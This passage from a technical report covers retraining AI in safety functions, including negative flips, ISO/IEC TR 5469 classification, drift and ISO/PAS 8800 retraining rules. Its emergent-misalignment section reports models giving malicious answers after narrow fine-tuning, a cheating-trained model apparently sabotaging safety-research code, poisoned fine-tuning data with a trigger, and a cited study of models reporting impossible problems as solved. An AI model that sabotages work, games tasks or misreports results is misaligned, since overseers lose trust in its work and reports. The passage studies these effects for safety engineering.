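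To separate real changes from chance, Cacioli asked each model 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each. From Llama 3 to 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but the model got reliably better at 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse at 10.3%. From Qwen 2.5 to 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with reliable improvement on 15.3% of the questions and reliable decline on 12.7%. Llama got worse in physics and Qwen in law. The Qwen losses may be due to chance, because randomly swapping the version labels could produce just as many.

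Repeated sampling also showed that a single run is unreliable. For the Llama update, comparing one answer per question missed 42% of the questions on which the model's behaviour had reliably changed, and 25% of the changes it flagged were not reliable. A developer who counts negative flips from one run of each version will therefore miss some real ones and investigate others that are only noise.

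Commercial models show the same mixture of gains and losses. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive versions the same instructions for grading how relevant a passage was to a search query, and compared the grades with human ones. Negative flips, where a correct grade became wrong, ranged from 2.3% of all cases (Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash) to 28.0% (GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini). The paper's text describes these percentages as shares of the correct judgements, but they fit its accuracy figures only as shares of all cases. From Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite, agreement with the human grades improved, but 5.7% of cases still went from right to wrong.

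The effect of an update also depended on how people used the model. On one of the two test collections, the move to GPT-5 Mini reduced exact agreement from 55.8% to 35.6% when the model graded passages directly, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% when the model answered a fixed list of questions about each passage before grading it. A supplier's claim that a new version is better may therefore not hold for every customer.

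There is less evidence on frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) tested several on engineering problems, some with hidden flaws. It initially found two gaps between versions, but only one remained when the researchers repeated the tests. The newer models tested were not consistently more accurate than the older ones.

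### Narrow training and broad changes in conduct

Besides changing which answers a language model gets right, fine-tuning can alter its general conduct. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure program code, and the model then gave malicious responses to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found it under other conditions, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of examples. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Owain Evans describes a model that Anthropic had trained to cheat on coding tasks. He says it tried to sabotage the work when the company used it in a real codebase for safety research.

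Not every narrow dataset has this effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which reviews the original experiment, reports that matched control datasets did not produce it. Further fine-tuning on harmless examples can reverse the shift, but the paper describes the robustness of such recoveries as largely unexplored.

Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, partly explain why a model trained on bad behaviour in one domain can behave badly in others. The model can learn the behaviour only in that domain or adopt it everywhere. They found that the general version fits the training data better and is more robust to disturbance, so ordinary training tends towards it. A hand detector that can only output "stop" or "continue" has little room for such a change, but the developer of a language model cannot assume that fine-tuning on one subject leaves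 the model's behaviour on other subjects unchanged.

Checking the new training data is a natural precaution, but Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass an automated screen and still make a small research model misaligned. A Claude model searched for such data over many attempts, in a deliberately one-sided stress test of one of several defences, so the result does not indicate how often ordinary data would cause the same harm.

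The effects of retraining are hard to assess partly because the effect of each example depends on the rest of the dataset. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on harmful examples that all contained a particular instruction. The model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, roughly the same rate as before fine-tuning. When they trained it on a mixture with only 20% harmful examples, the rate rose to 16% whenever the instruction was present, because the clean examples had taught the model to associate the bad behaviour with the instruction. An impact analysis that inspects only the newly added data would miss this interaction, since the added examples are harmless but strengthen the effect of harmful ones already in the dataset.

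### How far training methods can limit the change

Developers can make the avoidance of negative flips part of the training objective. Yan and colleagues add a penalty to the usual loss function for each training example:

penalty = (α + β × c) × distance between the old and new outputs

Here c is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. The constant α pulls the new model towards the old one on every input, and β adds a stronger pull where the old model was right. In the ImageNet experiment, when the same network was trained twice, the second run had negative flips on 6.44% of images relative to the first. With the penalty, negative flips fell to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. On a second dataset, of plants and animals, negative flips fell from 7.77% to 2.71%.

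This is the best-documented reduction, but a negative flip rate of 2.35% still means more than 1,100 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. A simpler method, giving extra weight to examples that the old model got right, barely reduced negative flips on ImageNet and increased them on the second collection. Averaging the outputs of many networks lowered the ImageNet rate to 1.70%, but used 187 million parameters instead of 12 million.

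Later methods address other kinds of update. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) covers the common case of retraining on the old and new data together. This produces many negative flips, and the paper proposes blending the old and new weights to reduce them. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) covers updates that add new categories. For language models, Cacioli reports that a compatibility adapter called MUSCLE reduced negative flips by up to 40%.

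A safety engineer may care more about one dangerous category than about average performance. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Fujitsu on a model that classifies images of cars for security uses. By adapting a network-repair technique, the team suppressed regressions for one specified class. This is a single case study, but its aim is close to the requirement for the guillotine, where retraining may add false stops but must not make the model miss hands it previously detected.

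Developers can also restrict which weights change, by freezing most layers or by training only a small adapter alongside the old weights. Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly, so a bad update is easy to undo. Neither method limits how many images the update affects, since every image still passes through the changed part.

If only the last layer changes, engineers can calculate a strict limit on how much the score can change. The score is a weighted sum of features, so it can change by at most the length of the weight-change vector times the length of the feature vector. In the three-weight detector, the weights changed by (−0.16, 0, −0.2), a vector of length 0.256. The longest possible feature vector, (1, 1, 1), has length 1.73, so no score could change by more than 0.44. Any image with an old score above 1.44 was certain to still stop the blade, including images nobody had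 tested. The blue glove, at 1.2, was in the range that needed new tests. The limit is much less useful for changes in earlier layers, because each later layer can amplify the effect, and the range that needs new tests may grow to include almost every image.

Developers might also try to use internal measurements to predict which answers will change. Sheng and Lu tested several, including the model's confidence and how far its internal representation of a question had moved between versions. No measurement worked best across all tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In three trials of measurements that compare the two versions, overall accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 percentage points, but they had chosen those measurements after seeing the results. *Beyond Learning* (2026) proposes transplanting parts of a model to restore lost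 abilities, but this assumes that the computations for a task are concentrated in a few layers.

Penalising a model for departing from the old one during retraining can also limit changes in behaviour. Soligo and colleagues used such a penalty to train a model that misbehaved only in the narrow domain of its training data, so such data does not always cause broad misalignment. A developer still has to choose which behaviour to protect and measure. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that automated AI researchers had reduced alignment failures in language models through additional training. The company cautioned that the training may have degraded important capabilities it did not measure, and it had not tested whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

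## How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI and treats change

The seriousness of retraining's side effects depends on what the model does in the machine. If a retrained network plans the guillotine's cuts badly, the print shop wastes paper, but if it fails to detect a hand, an operator may lose a finger. TR 5469 therefore classifies each use of AI by usage level and technology class. The usage level, from A1 to D, describes how directly the AI affects a safety function. The technology class, from I to III, describes how far known methods can assure the technology. Together they determine which safety methods the developer can use.

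### Usage levels

The table follows the definitions in the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition, with examples from the guillotine.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, can make decisions automatically | Network that stops the blade when it detects a hand | Offline only |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, makes no automatic decisions | Network that tells a technician that the brake is wearing out | Offline only |
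| B1 | Development tool only, automatic decisions possible | Tool that writes the code for the protective stop | Offline only |
| B2 | Development tool only, no automatic decisions | Tool that suggests extra test cases | Offline only |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Camera that warns operators before they reach the light beams | Offline only |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and control of the AI's behaviour | Sandboxed program that plans cuts to save paper | Online possible |

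The definitions of B1 and B2 are hard to interpret, so the two tools in the table are only one reading of them.

A diagnostic aid at level A2 can be important even though it makes no decisions. The network adds little if a technician inspects the brake every month anyway. But if the manufacturer has dropped those inspections because it trusts the network, a missed warning may leave the guillotine with a worn brake and a blade that stops too late. TR 5469 notes that the evaluation can change with the diagnostic's role, so the developer needs to know that role before deciding how thoroughly to test a retrained version.

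The boundary between C and D is also hard to place, because a sandbox restricts what the cut-planning program can read and write but not what the operator does with the plan. If a retrained version plans more and smaller cuts, the operator reaches under the blade more often and relies more often on the light beams. This raises the demand rate on a safety system, and TR 5469 gives a change in that rate as its example of level C. The program belongs at D only if its plans cannot have this effect, perhaps because ordinary software limits the number of cuts per hour.

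A recent design for refuelling ships raises the same question. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread, so that operators can act before the gas reaches the concentration that triggers an emergency shutdown. The paper assigns the system to level D because the shutdown system works independently of it, and notes that this level allows online updating. But the forecasts are meant to avoid shutdowns, so if they work well they lower the demand rate on the shutdown system, which suggests level C.

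The difference matters when the safety argument relies on the forecasts. Suppose, for illustration, that leaks would trigger the shutdown system once every two years and that the system fails once in 100 demands. A dangerous event would then occur about once in 200 years. If forecasts prevent four out of five of those demands, the interval grows to 1,000 years, but an update that ruins the forecasts brings it back to 200 years, even though the shutdown system has not changed. Level D is easier to defend if the safety argument claims only the 200-year figure, because that figure does not depend on good forecasts. TR 5469 allows either level for systems that help a human supervisor foresee the outcome of a decision.

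### Technology classes

Developers can build and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards cover only part of what is needed, but developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough. For Class III, the existing standards do not work, and no known additional methods would reduce the risk enough.

Class III therefore describes the state of knowledge when ISO and IEC published the report, and a technology can leave the class as research advances. Until it does, the classification offers no way to use that technology at levels A1 to C. At level D, the class makes no difference, because the protection comes from segregation. A large language model could plan cuts inside a sandbox even if nobody could show that it could safely control the blade. A later passage of TR 5469 does mention statistical evaluation as part of the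 justification for both Class II and Class III technologies, but it does not explain how this would make up for the missing methods.

The class of a model depends largely on how well people understand its parameters. If engineers set the parameters by hand, as in a simple linear formula, the model is Class I. It can also be Class I if an algorithm fitted the parameters and engineers then analysed and verified them, as they could with the two constants in the stopping-distance formula. The parameters of many neural networks are too complex for this, but a developer can sometimes extract what a network has learned and write it as ordinary software.

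TR 5469 works through two examples, a network that processes camera images in a car and one that helps a warehouse robot stop for obstacles. Both are level A1 and Class II. The argument for Class II is that developers can find methods for each property the network needs, but the report analyzes only one property in detail in each example and sets no general threshold for how effective the methods must be. The developer therefore has to defend the classification, and an assessor may reject it.

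Retraining can undermine that claim. Suppose the guillotine's manufacturer used a formal proof to show that small changes in an image never alter the small network's decision, and now wants to train a much larger network. TR 5469 notes that such proofs are difficult to scale up. If the proof doesn't work for the larger network and nothing replaces it, that network may be Class III. An impact analysis should therefore start by checking whether the old usage level and technology class still apply.

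### Why online learning appears only at level D

A note in TR 5469's classification table limits usage levels A1 to C to "static (offline)" learning during development. Only the note for level D allows online learning. The limit depends on the usage level, not the class, so it applies even to models that engineers understand completely. For example, a formula at level A1 that calculates a guillotine's stopping distance could not refit its two constants while the machine was in use.

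The manufacturer may still retrain the network in its laboratory. Since the note refers to learning "during development", each retraining is best understood as a return to development. The limit also applies to development tools at B1 and B2, so a coding assistant that learned from engineers' corrections as they worked would not fit the table.

The limit is weaker than a ban, because TR 5469 presents the table only as an example classification. Elsewhere it says only that systems that change their own behaviour need very careful consideration before use at levels A to C. A developer who used online learning at level C would not violate any requirement of the report, but the report gives no worked method for doing so. The IEC 61508 entry on dynamic reconfiguration may be a further obstacle.

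Some adaptation does not count as learning. For example, the guillotine's camera might brighten dark images with a fixed formula, which the developer can test in advance over the whole range of light levels. TR 5469 mentions correction factors of this kind for cases where retraining is not feasible.

At level D, the developer must show that the segregation works for any plan the cut-planning program might produce, instead of retesting the program every time it learns something. Flehmig and colleagues leave the updating component out of their design, so the design provides no practical evidence about online updating.

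### Acceptance criteria in three stages

Class II developers need criteria that the existing standards do not supply. TR 5469 derives them by dividing an AI system into three stages:

- Data acquisition obtains the inputs and data, such as labelled images of hands.
- Knowledge induction draws on the data and on human knowledge, and includes training.
- Processing generates the outputs, and includes running the trained network on a new image.

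The stages are not a life cycle. Their purpose is to make developers examine the data as well as the program.

At each stage, the developer chooses desirable properties, breaks each into topics, finds methods to address them, and sets criteria for accepting the methods and their results. For the warehouse robot, one property is verifiability and one topic is how to tell when verification is complete. The developer considers how much test data to use, what kind, and how often to refresh them. One criterion is a rule, set in advance, for when to stop testing. In the car example, one criterion for labelling is that two people independently mark the lane edges in each image, pixel by pixel, and a third person also marks a random 10% of the images. Neither example gives a pass mark for safety, such as the largest acceptable share of missed pedestrians.

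The developer must also show that the criteria agree with a general principle of acceptable risk. One such principle is to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Another, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, is that the new system should be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. GAMAB suits retraining because the old version provides an obvious comparison. However, a retrained detector could satisfy GAMAB overall despite negative flips, so a developer who wants to prevent them needs a separate criterion.

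TR 5469 does not specify which stages retraining reopens, but this follows from what the developer has changed. In this table, "reopened" means the developer needs new evidence for that stage.

| Change to the hand detector | Data acquisition | Knowledge induction | Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with added images | Reopened | Reopened | Reopened |
| Retraining on the same images with a new random seed | Kept | Reopened | Reopened |
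| Lower score threshold, same parameters | Kept | Kept | Reopened |
| New camera, same parameters | Reopened | Reopened if the old images no longer match | Reopened |

Retraining, even on the same images, affects every property in the two examples. In the car example, all seven properties, including generalization and robustness, apply to processing. In the robot example, five of the six do, and the sixth, explainability, applies to knowledge induction.

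After retraining, the list of properties and the acceptance criteria remain valid if the hazards and the machine are the same. Checks on the labels of old images also remain valid. TR 5469 suggests analysing the offline training process for possible sources of bias with failure modes and effects analysis, a standard method of working out how each step could go wrong and what would follow. That analysis still applies if the manufacturer trains the new version in the same way.

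For the test data, TR 5469 lists four questions:

- Do the data include every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis?
- Do they cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause each risk?
- Are they large and diverse enough for each situation?
- Are the model's results stable under the variations that engineers expect in the inputs?

After retraining a model, the manufacturer may be able to reuse most of its answers about scenarios and variations. But the answer about stability depends on the results of a particular model, so the manufacturer has to test the new version.

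### How the report interprets the rules on modification

Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the tables of techniques in IEC 61508-3 and comments on how each technique applies to AI. For most of the techniques in Table A.8, which covers modification, it notes only that they also apply to AI. The main addition is that impact analysis should consider whether the AI is suitable for the context in which it will operate. If the print shop starts cutting transparent film, the hand detector may need a new analysis even though its code and parameters are the same.

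The developer should also plan for every foreseeable event that could trigger a change. TR 5469's examples are planned continuous changes, detected anomalies and the "aging of demands", which presumably means requirements going out of date. Because these events are foreseeable, change management belongs in the original safety planning, for example as a "model change protocol" that defines what to do in each case. Some regulators have their own versions of this idea.

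TR 5469 provides no template for a change protocol. A protocol for the guillotine might allow retraining whenever print shops report a new type of glove, provided that the architecture and the training program stay the same. It would specify how many images to add, which tests to repeat, the largest acceptable number of new missed hands and who approves the release. It would not cover a new camera or a larger network, which would need the full modification procedure.

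Much of the analysis therefore takes place before the first approval, whereas the ordinary IEC 61508 procedure starts with a request for a particular change. The protocol cannot fully replace the later analysis, because nobody can predict which of the network's decisions will change.

This uncertainty also affects how much to retest. According to TR 5469, revalidating the complete system is appropriate "depending on the impact of a change", and regression validation also applies. The braking engineers could determine the impact by tracing which modules used the slip threshold, but the guillotine's manufacturer has to run tests to determine it. It could first run both versions of the network on all the stored images and use the differences to decide which tests to repeat on a real machine. The whole network is the changed module, and the program that receives its scores is an affected module.

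The comments on traceability are harder to accept. The annex treats tracing between the safety requirements and the modification plan as applicable to AI. According to another of its tables, the requirements themselves can be difficult to write, since a goal of detecting all pedestrians doesn't specify whether a person in a wheelchair counts as one. The manufacturer can link a requirement to detect gloved hands to a set of glove images and tests, but cannot trace it further to particular weights.

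For configuration management, TR 5469 recommends controlling data, including their origin, quality and access rights, throughout the model's life. It suggests a process similar to the one in Annex C of ISO 26262-6, which covers configuration and calibration data. The rules for calibration data are thus useful for storing and protecting training data as well as weights.

According to a note, Annex A applies to Class I elements and Annex B covers Class II. A deep network that detects hands is Class II at best, so applying Annex A's comments to it is an inference. The inference is reasonable because the approach to Class II starts from existing standards and adds further methods. The main text, which is not limited to Class I, also calls for regression validation in iterative learning cycles, and some of Annex A's comments discuss deep neural networks. But Annex A lists these techniques as applicable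 in a setting where existing methods are sufficient, so a developer should treat them as a minimum for a deep network.

### Drift and planning for updates

A model with fixed parameters can become less safe because its surroundings change. In data drift, the inputs move away from the training data, for example because the print shop has replaced its lamps or the camera has a new sensor. Sometimes the training data never matched the real conditions. TR 5469 also classes this as data drift, and recommends better data and retraining.

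In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the correct output changes. The example in TR 5469 is a system that uses distance measurements to judge how close an operator may come to a machine. If somebody speeds up the machine, a distance that used to be safe no longer is. TR 5469's definition also includes a change in the distribution of inputs, which does not occur in this example. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024), India's edition of ISO/IEC 5338, defines the terms more simply, with data drift as a deviation in the production data and concept drift as a deviation in the desired output.

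The two kinds of drift affect the old evidence differently. If the print shop changes its lamps, what counts as a hand does not change, so the labels on the old images remain correct. The manufacturer adds images taken under the new lamps, retrains the network and repeats the old tests alongside new ones.

Now suppose a heavier blade takes 0.3 seconds to stop instead of 0.2. A hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 60 centimetres in that time, up from 40. A hand 50 centimetres away used to be far enough and is now too close, so any image that shows one has the wrong label. A network retrained on the old labels could pass all the old tests and still stop the blade too late. The manufacturer has to correct the labels in both the training data and the test data before retraining.

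According to TR 5469, systems should ideally detect drift and distinguish it from noise. One method is to watch for changes in the model's error rate. This requires monitoring in service and a way to update the model, and both raise new safety questions. The machine must install updates only when it is safe to do so. For instance, a guillotine should not load new parameters while the blade is moving. The machine must also detect failed installations.

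TR 5469 states that developers assess update procedures from the earliest stages of system design. Some of the features needed for updates are difficult to add later. If a controller has memory for only one parameter file, it cannot return to the old version when the new one fails. If a camera never stores images, the manufacturer may have no data for recognizing drift or retraining the network.

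### From guidance to requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440

The planned TS 22440 series should turn some of this guidance into requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* entered the work programme in May 2024, and in October 2026 Flehmig and colleagues still described the series as a committee draft. According to DIN, Part 1 will set requirements on terminology, properties, risk factors, processes, methods, techniques and architectures. TR 5469 covers largely the same subjects but only gives information. Part 2 gives guidance on the same subjects as Part 1. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, it includes specific details on machine learning and discusses in general terms how security threats can affect safety.

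The scope will also include AI tools that help verify safety functions, which DIN lists alongside the design and development tools already in TR 5469. If a manufacturer uses a language model to write regression tests for each new version of its hand detector, an update to the language model could affect the evidence for the detector. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), a set of slides from a project on using Linux in safety-related systems, mentions that the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Qualifying a tool means showing that it is trustworthy enough for its task.

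Shortly before the working group met in Sydney, Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, gave an impression of the direction of the work in a mailing-list message, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025). He stressed requirement management, configuration management and solid proof that the concept is valid, and contrasted this with putting data into a system and cheering if it behaves nicely. The message gives one engineer's view and does not quote the draft.

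None of these descriptions mentions retraining, a model change protocol or a limit on online learning. Configuration management comes closest, since it would at least require the manufacturer to identify each version of the model and its data. A manufacturer designing a camera-equipped guillotine now can write a change protocol based on TR 5469, but may have to revise it when ISO and IEC publish the requirements.

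## How ISO/PAS 8800 handles retraining in road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800 has given carmakers requirements for AI in safety functions since December 2024, while most other manufacturers are still waiting for theirs. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026) counts 49 requirements in the specification. Clause 14, on measures during operation, includes a subclause on retraining, revalidation, re-approval and redeployment. The requirements cover the steps a manufacturer has to take but mostly don't specify how much evidence is enough.

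ISO sells the full text, and the free preview contains only the contents list and introductory pages. Most public information about clause 14 therefore comes from summaries by assessors, engineers and researchers.

### Why each project needs its own argument

IEC 61508 lists techniques to apply after a change to ordinary software, but ISO chose not to write such a list for AI in road vehicles. According to the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, the applications vary too widely and the technology changes too quickly for detailed process or product requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk to be possible. The specification instead focuses on principles for building a project-specific assurance argument.

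The safety arguments for a battery-charge estimator and a pedestrian detector rest on different claims, so new weights undermine different parts of each argument. After retraining, the developer has to find each claim in its own argument that depends on the old model or data.

### From a gap in the data to a hazard

Much of ISO/PAS 8800 deals with functional insufficiencies, which are limitations in a system's performance or specification that can lead to hazardous behaviour under particular conditions, called triggering conditions. This behaviour can occur without any hardware or software failure. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld mention a 2023 robotaxi incident in San Francisco in which the technical investigation found no such failure.

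Suppose a car has an emergency-braking system that relies on a neural network to detect people in camera images. A gap in the training data can lead to a hazard in five steps:

1. The training data contain very few people on electric scooters (the root cause).
2. The network is poor at recognising them (the functional insufficiency).
3. A rider crosses in front of the car at dusk (the triggering condition).
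4. The network reports a clear road (the AI error).
5. The car does not brake (the hazardous behaviour).

A manufacturer that learns of such an event has to trace it back through the chain to its root cause. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* lists the data, the safety requirements and the design of the model as possible causes. If the requirements never mentioned scooter riders, adding images of them and retraining would fix only the current version, because nobody would have to test the next one for scooter riders.

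ISO/PAS 8800 helps prevent this by requiring each refined safety requirement for the AI to trace either to something external, such as a vehicle-level requirement or a critical scenario, or to the root causes and triggering conditions of insufficiencies. Hawkins (2025) reproduces this and many of the specification's other requirements in a BSI guide, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*.

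### How it fits with the other vehicle standards

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system, such as a memory fault that corrupts the detector's weights, and extends ISO 21448 to cover the system's functional insufficiencies. ISO 21448 applies to functions that depend on situational awareness from sensors, but ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some AI outside that scope. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance.

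Hazard analysis remains at the level of the whole vehicle, under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or a more specific document such as ISO/TS 5083, which covers automated driving systems. Annex B of ISO/TS 5083 applies ISO/PAS 8800 to those systems. Adding scooter images to the braking network would probably not change the list of vehicle hazards. But if the manufacturer also uses the improved network to let the car brake automatically at higher speeds, it has to revisit the vehicle-level analysis first.

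Retraining a component can be unsafe even if its risk is rated low under ISO 26262. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a perception system that determines whether a car is on a motorway where the driver may let go of the wheel. The system might mistake a nearby road for the motorway and offer hands-off driving there. The paper's ISO 26262 analysis rates this risk as QM (quality management), so no ASIL applies. Its ISO 21448 analysis gives the same feature severity and controllability ratings above zero, so the manufacturer still has to assess the remaining risk. A team that relied on the QM rating and retrained the system under its ordinary quality process could miss a new hazard.

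### What clause 14 requires

*AI & Safety in Automotive Applications* (O'Brien, 2025) lists clause 14's requirements separately from the methods that the assessment company exida considers practical. The table combines these requirements with one on modified systems, reported by Abbaspour and colleagues, and one on datasets, reproduced by Hawkins. The last column gives exida's advice.

| Subject | Requirement | Advice |
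|---|---|---|
| Operation in general | Have a process to assure AI safety | Identify and monitor the factors in the data that most affect the model |
| Field events | Identify and evaluate safety-related events, and mitigate them if necessary | Detect inputs that are unlike the training data |
| Risk over time | Carry out periodic maintenance to keep the AI risk acceptable | Monitor for drift in the data |
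| Modified AI system | Re-approve it before it returns to operation | None listed |
| Datasets | Define a life cycle that includes maintenance and takes account of insufficiencies seen in deployment | Check that training and test data cover the full range of important factors |

ISO also has guidance on modifying a model. In ISO's August 2024 draft, this guidance was in an informative annex, so a manufacturer could conform without following it.

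### A retraining from field data to redeployment

**Field data collection (14.7).** Missed detections are harder to collect than false alarms, because the car has no record of a person it did not detect. The manufacturer needs another signal, such as a driver braking hard while the network reported a clear road. It can also monitor the inputs. O'Brien suggests checking whether new images map to the expected regions of the network's embedding space, which is its internal numerical representation of images. Images that fall outside those regions may show something new, such as a scooter.

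Part of this work may take place on the manufacturer's servers. ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover the development of AI outside the vehicle, although ISO gives field monitoring outside the vehicle as an example of something that can affect safety indirectly. A model that sorts incoming video on those servers could, for instance, delay a retraining by discarding the scooter clips.

**Field risk evaluation (14.8.1).** The manufacturer then has to work out how serious the problem is. O'Brien presents a formula for a model's failure rate in a given operating domain:

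failure rate = sum over all contexts of (failure rate in that context × how often the context occurs)

With invented numbers, and only two contexts, the formula gives these results for the braking network:

| Situation | Scooter riders among people encountered | Scooter riders missed | Other people missed | Total missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model at release | 1% | 5% | 0.10% | 1.5 |
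| Old model two years later | 6% | 5% | 0.10% | 3.9 |
| Retrained model | 6% | 1% | 0.12% | 1.7 |

Between the first two rows, the total rises to more than two and a half times its original value because there are more scooters on the road, even though the model is unchanged. The manufacturer can calculate the second row without new tests as long as the miss rates within each context stay the same. That is a reasonable assumption for fixed weights if the contexts are narrow enough, but retraining may change every miss rate, so the third row needs new measurements. The formula also treats all misses alike, whereas a full risk evaluation would account for speed and the likely severity of injuries.

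**Countermeasures (14.8.2).** Retraining is one option, but collecting and labelling images takes time. In the meantime, the manufacturer might lower the score at which the network reports a person. The network would miss fewer riders, but the vehicle would brake unnecessarily more often, which increases the risk of rear-end collisions. For an automated driving function, the manufacturer could also narrow the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed and approved to operate, for example by excluding city centres. Subclause 14.6.3 covers safe operation guidance, but a warning to drivers is weak protection when the system exists to react faster than they do.

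**Retraining, revalidation, re-approval and redeployment (14.8.3).** Abbaspour and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800 requires any modified AI system to be re-approved before it returns to operation. Under that wording, both the retrained network and the lower score threshold need re-approval, although the threshold is much easier to analyse. Because the specification is voluntary, this re-approval is best understood as the manufacturer's own release decision, separate from vehicle type approval by a public authority.

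The testing requirements that Hawkins reproduces suggest what revalidation involves. The manufacturer has to show that the AI system meets its safety requirements and provide confidence that it has no unintended functions. The manufacturer tests components alone where possible, then tests the integrated AI system, and then confirms that the vehicle-level safety requirements are met. Every test case for a component needs pass/fail criteria. Hawkins's guide does not cover clause 14 and lists no lighter set of tests for a model that replaces an earlier one.

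As with the hand detector, a better total can hide new weaknesses. The retrained network in the table misses fewer than half as many people as the old one would on the same roads. But it misses 20% more people who are not on scooters, and they make up 94% of the people it encounters. The manufacturer needs a separate pass/fail criterion for pedestrians and cyclists to detect this increase.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) includes "continuous learning and adaptation based on real-world data" in its summary of the life cycle. This should not be read as permission for cars to learn while driving, because a network that adjusted its own weights every day would be a modified AI system every day, and each version would need re-approval. ISO also relates the specification's guidance to usage levels A1, A2 and C of TR 5469, and that report's example classification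 limits all three to offline learning.

**Periodic re-evaluation of the argument (14.5).** The manufacturer also has to review the assurance argument periodically, even when it has not changed the model. In this example, the argument assumed that scooter riders would be 1% of the people encountered, which gradually became false. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* similarly calls for in-service monitoring to check that the assumptions made during training still hold.

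Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld reproduce the life cycle as a diagram with decision points on whether the argument is valid, whether the safety requirements are still valid, and whether the surrounding vehicle system needs additional measures. A failed review can therefore lead to a new model, new requirements, or a change elsewhere in the car.

### Dataset maintenance

ISO/PAS 8800 devotes subclause 11.4.9 to dataset maintenance. According to Hawkins, the dataset life cycle must support iterative development and respond to changes in the safety requirements and to insufficiencies observed in deployment. Each dataset requirement must also be traceable to the AI safety requirements. For example, a manufacturer that adds a requirement to detect scooter riders needs a matching dataset requirement, perhaps for images of riders at different distances, in rain and at night.

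Maintaining a dataset includes correcting old labels as well as adding files. In the old dataset, some labellers may have marked scooter riders as pedestrians and others as cyclists, while the rest left them unmarked. The manufacturer has to choose one rule and correct the old labels, or the network will learn from contradictory examples. The test data needs the same corrections, which alters the old model's score even though the model is the same. To compare the old and new models fairly, the manufacturer has to run both on the corrected test set.

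### Confidence in training tools

Clause 15 covers AI development frameworks (the software libraries developers use to build and train models) and the other tools that support the life cycle. ISO 26262 already requires developers to assess whether a fault in an ordinary software tool could introduce an error into the product or leave one undetected, and how likely they are to notice.

Training frameworks can cause errors that are hard to notice. For example, a new version of the framework might shrink images slightly differently from the software in the car. The network would train normally and pass its laboratory tests, but on the road it would receive images that differ from those it learned from. Hawkins also reproduces a requirement that the developer identify differences between the development environment and the target execution environment and evaluate their effect on safety. If both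 the framework and the data have changed, the manufacturer can train the network on the old data with the new framework to find out which change caused a difference.

One weakness of ISO/PAS 8800 is that it gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. One safety engineer told Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld that developers can now automate data labelling very effectively. But if the labelling network misses scooter riders at dusk, the training and test labels will both omit them, and the retrained detector could pass every test without being able to detect them.

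### Criticism and replies

ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify whether missing 1.7 people in 1,000 is acceptable. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the methods behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver having to watch the road. They object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It relies on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for this step, but they consider ISO 21448 vague on how to do it. They also argue that ISO 26262 expects developers to resolve every error they identify, which is unrealistic because a perception system will always make some mistakes.

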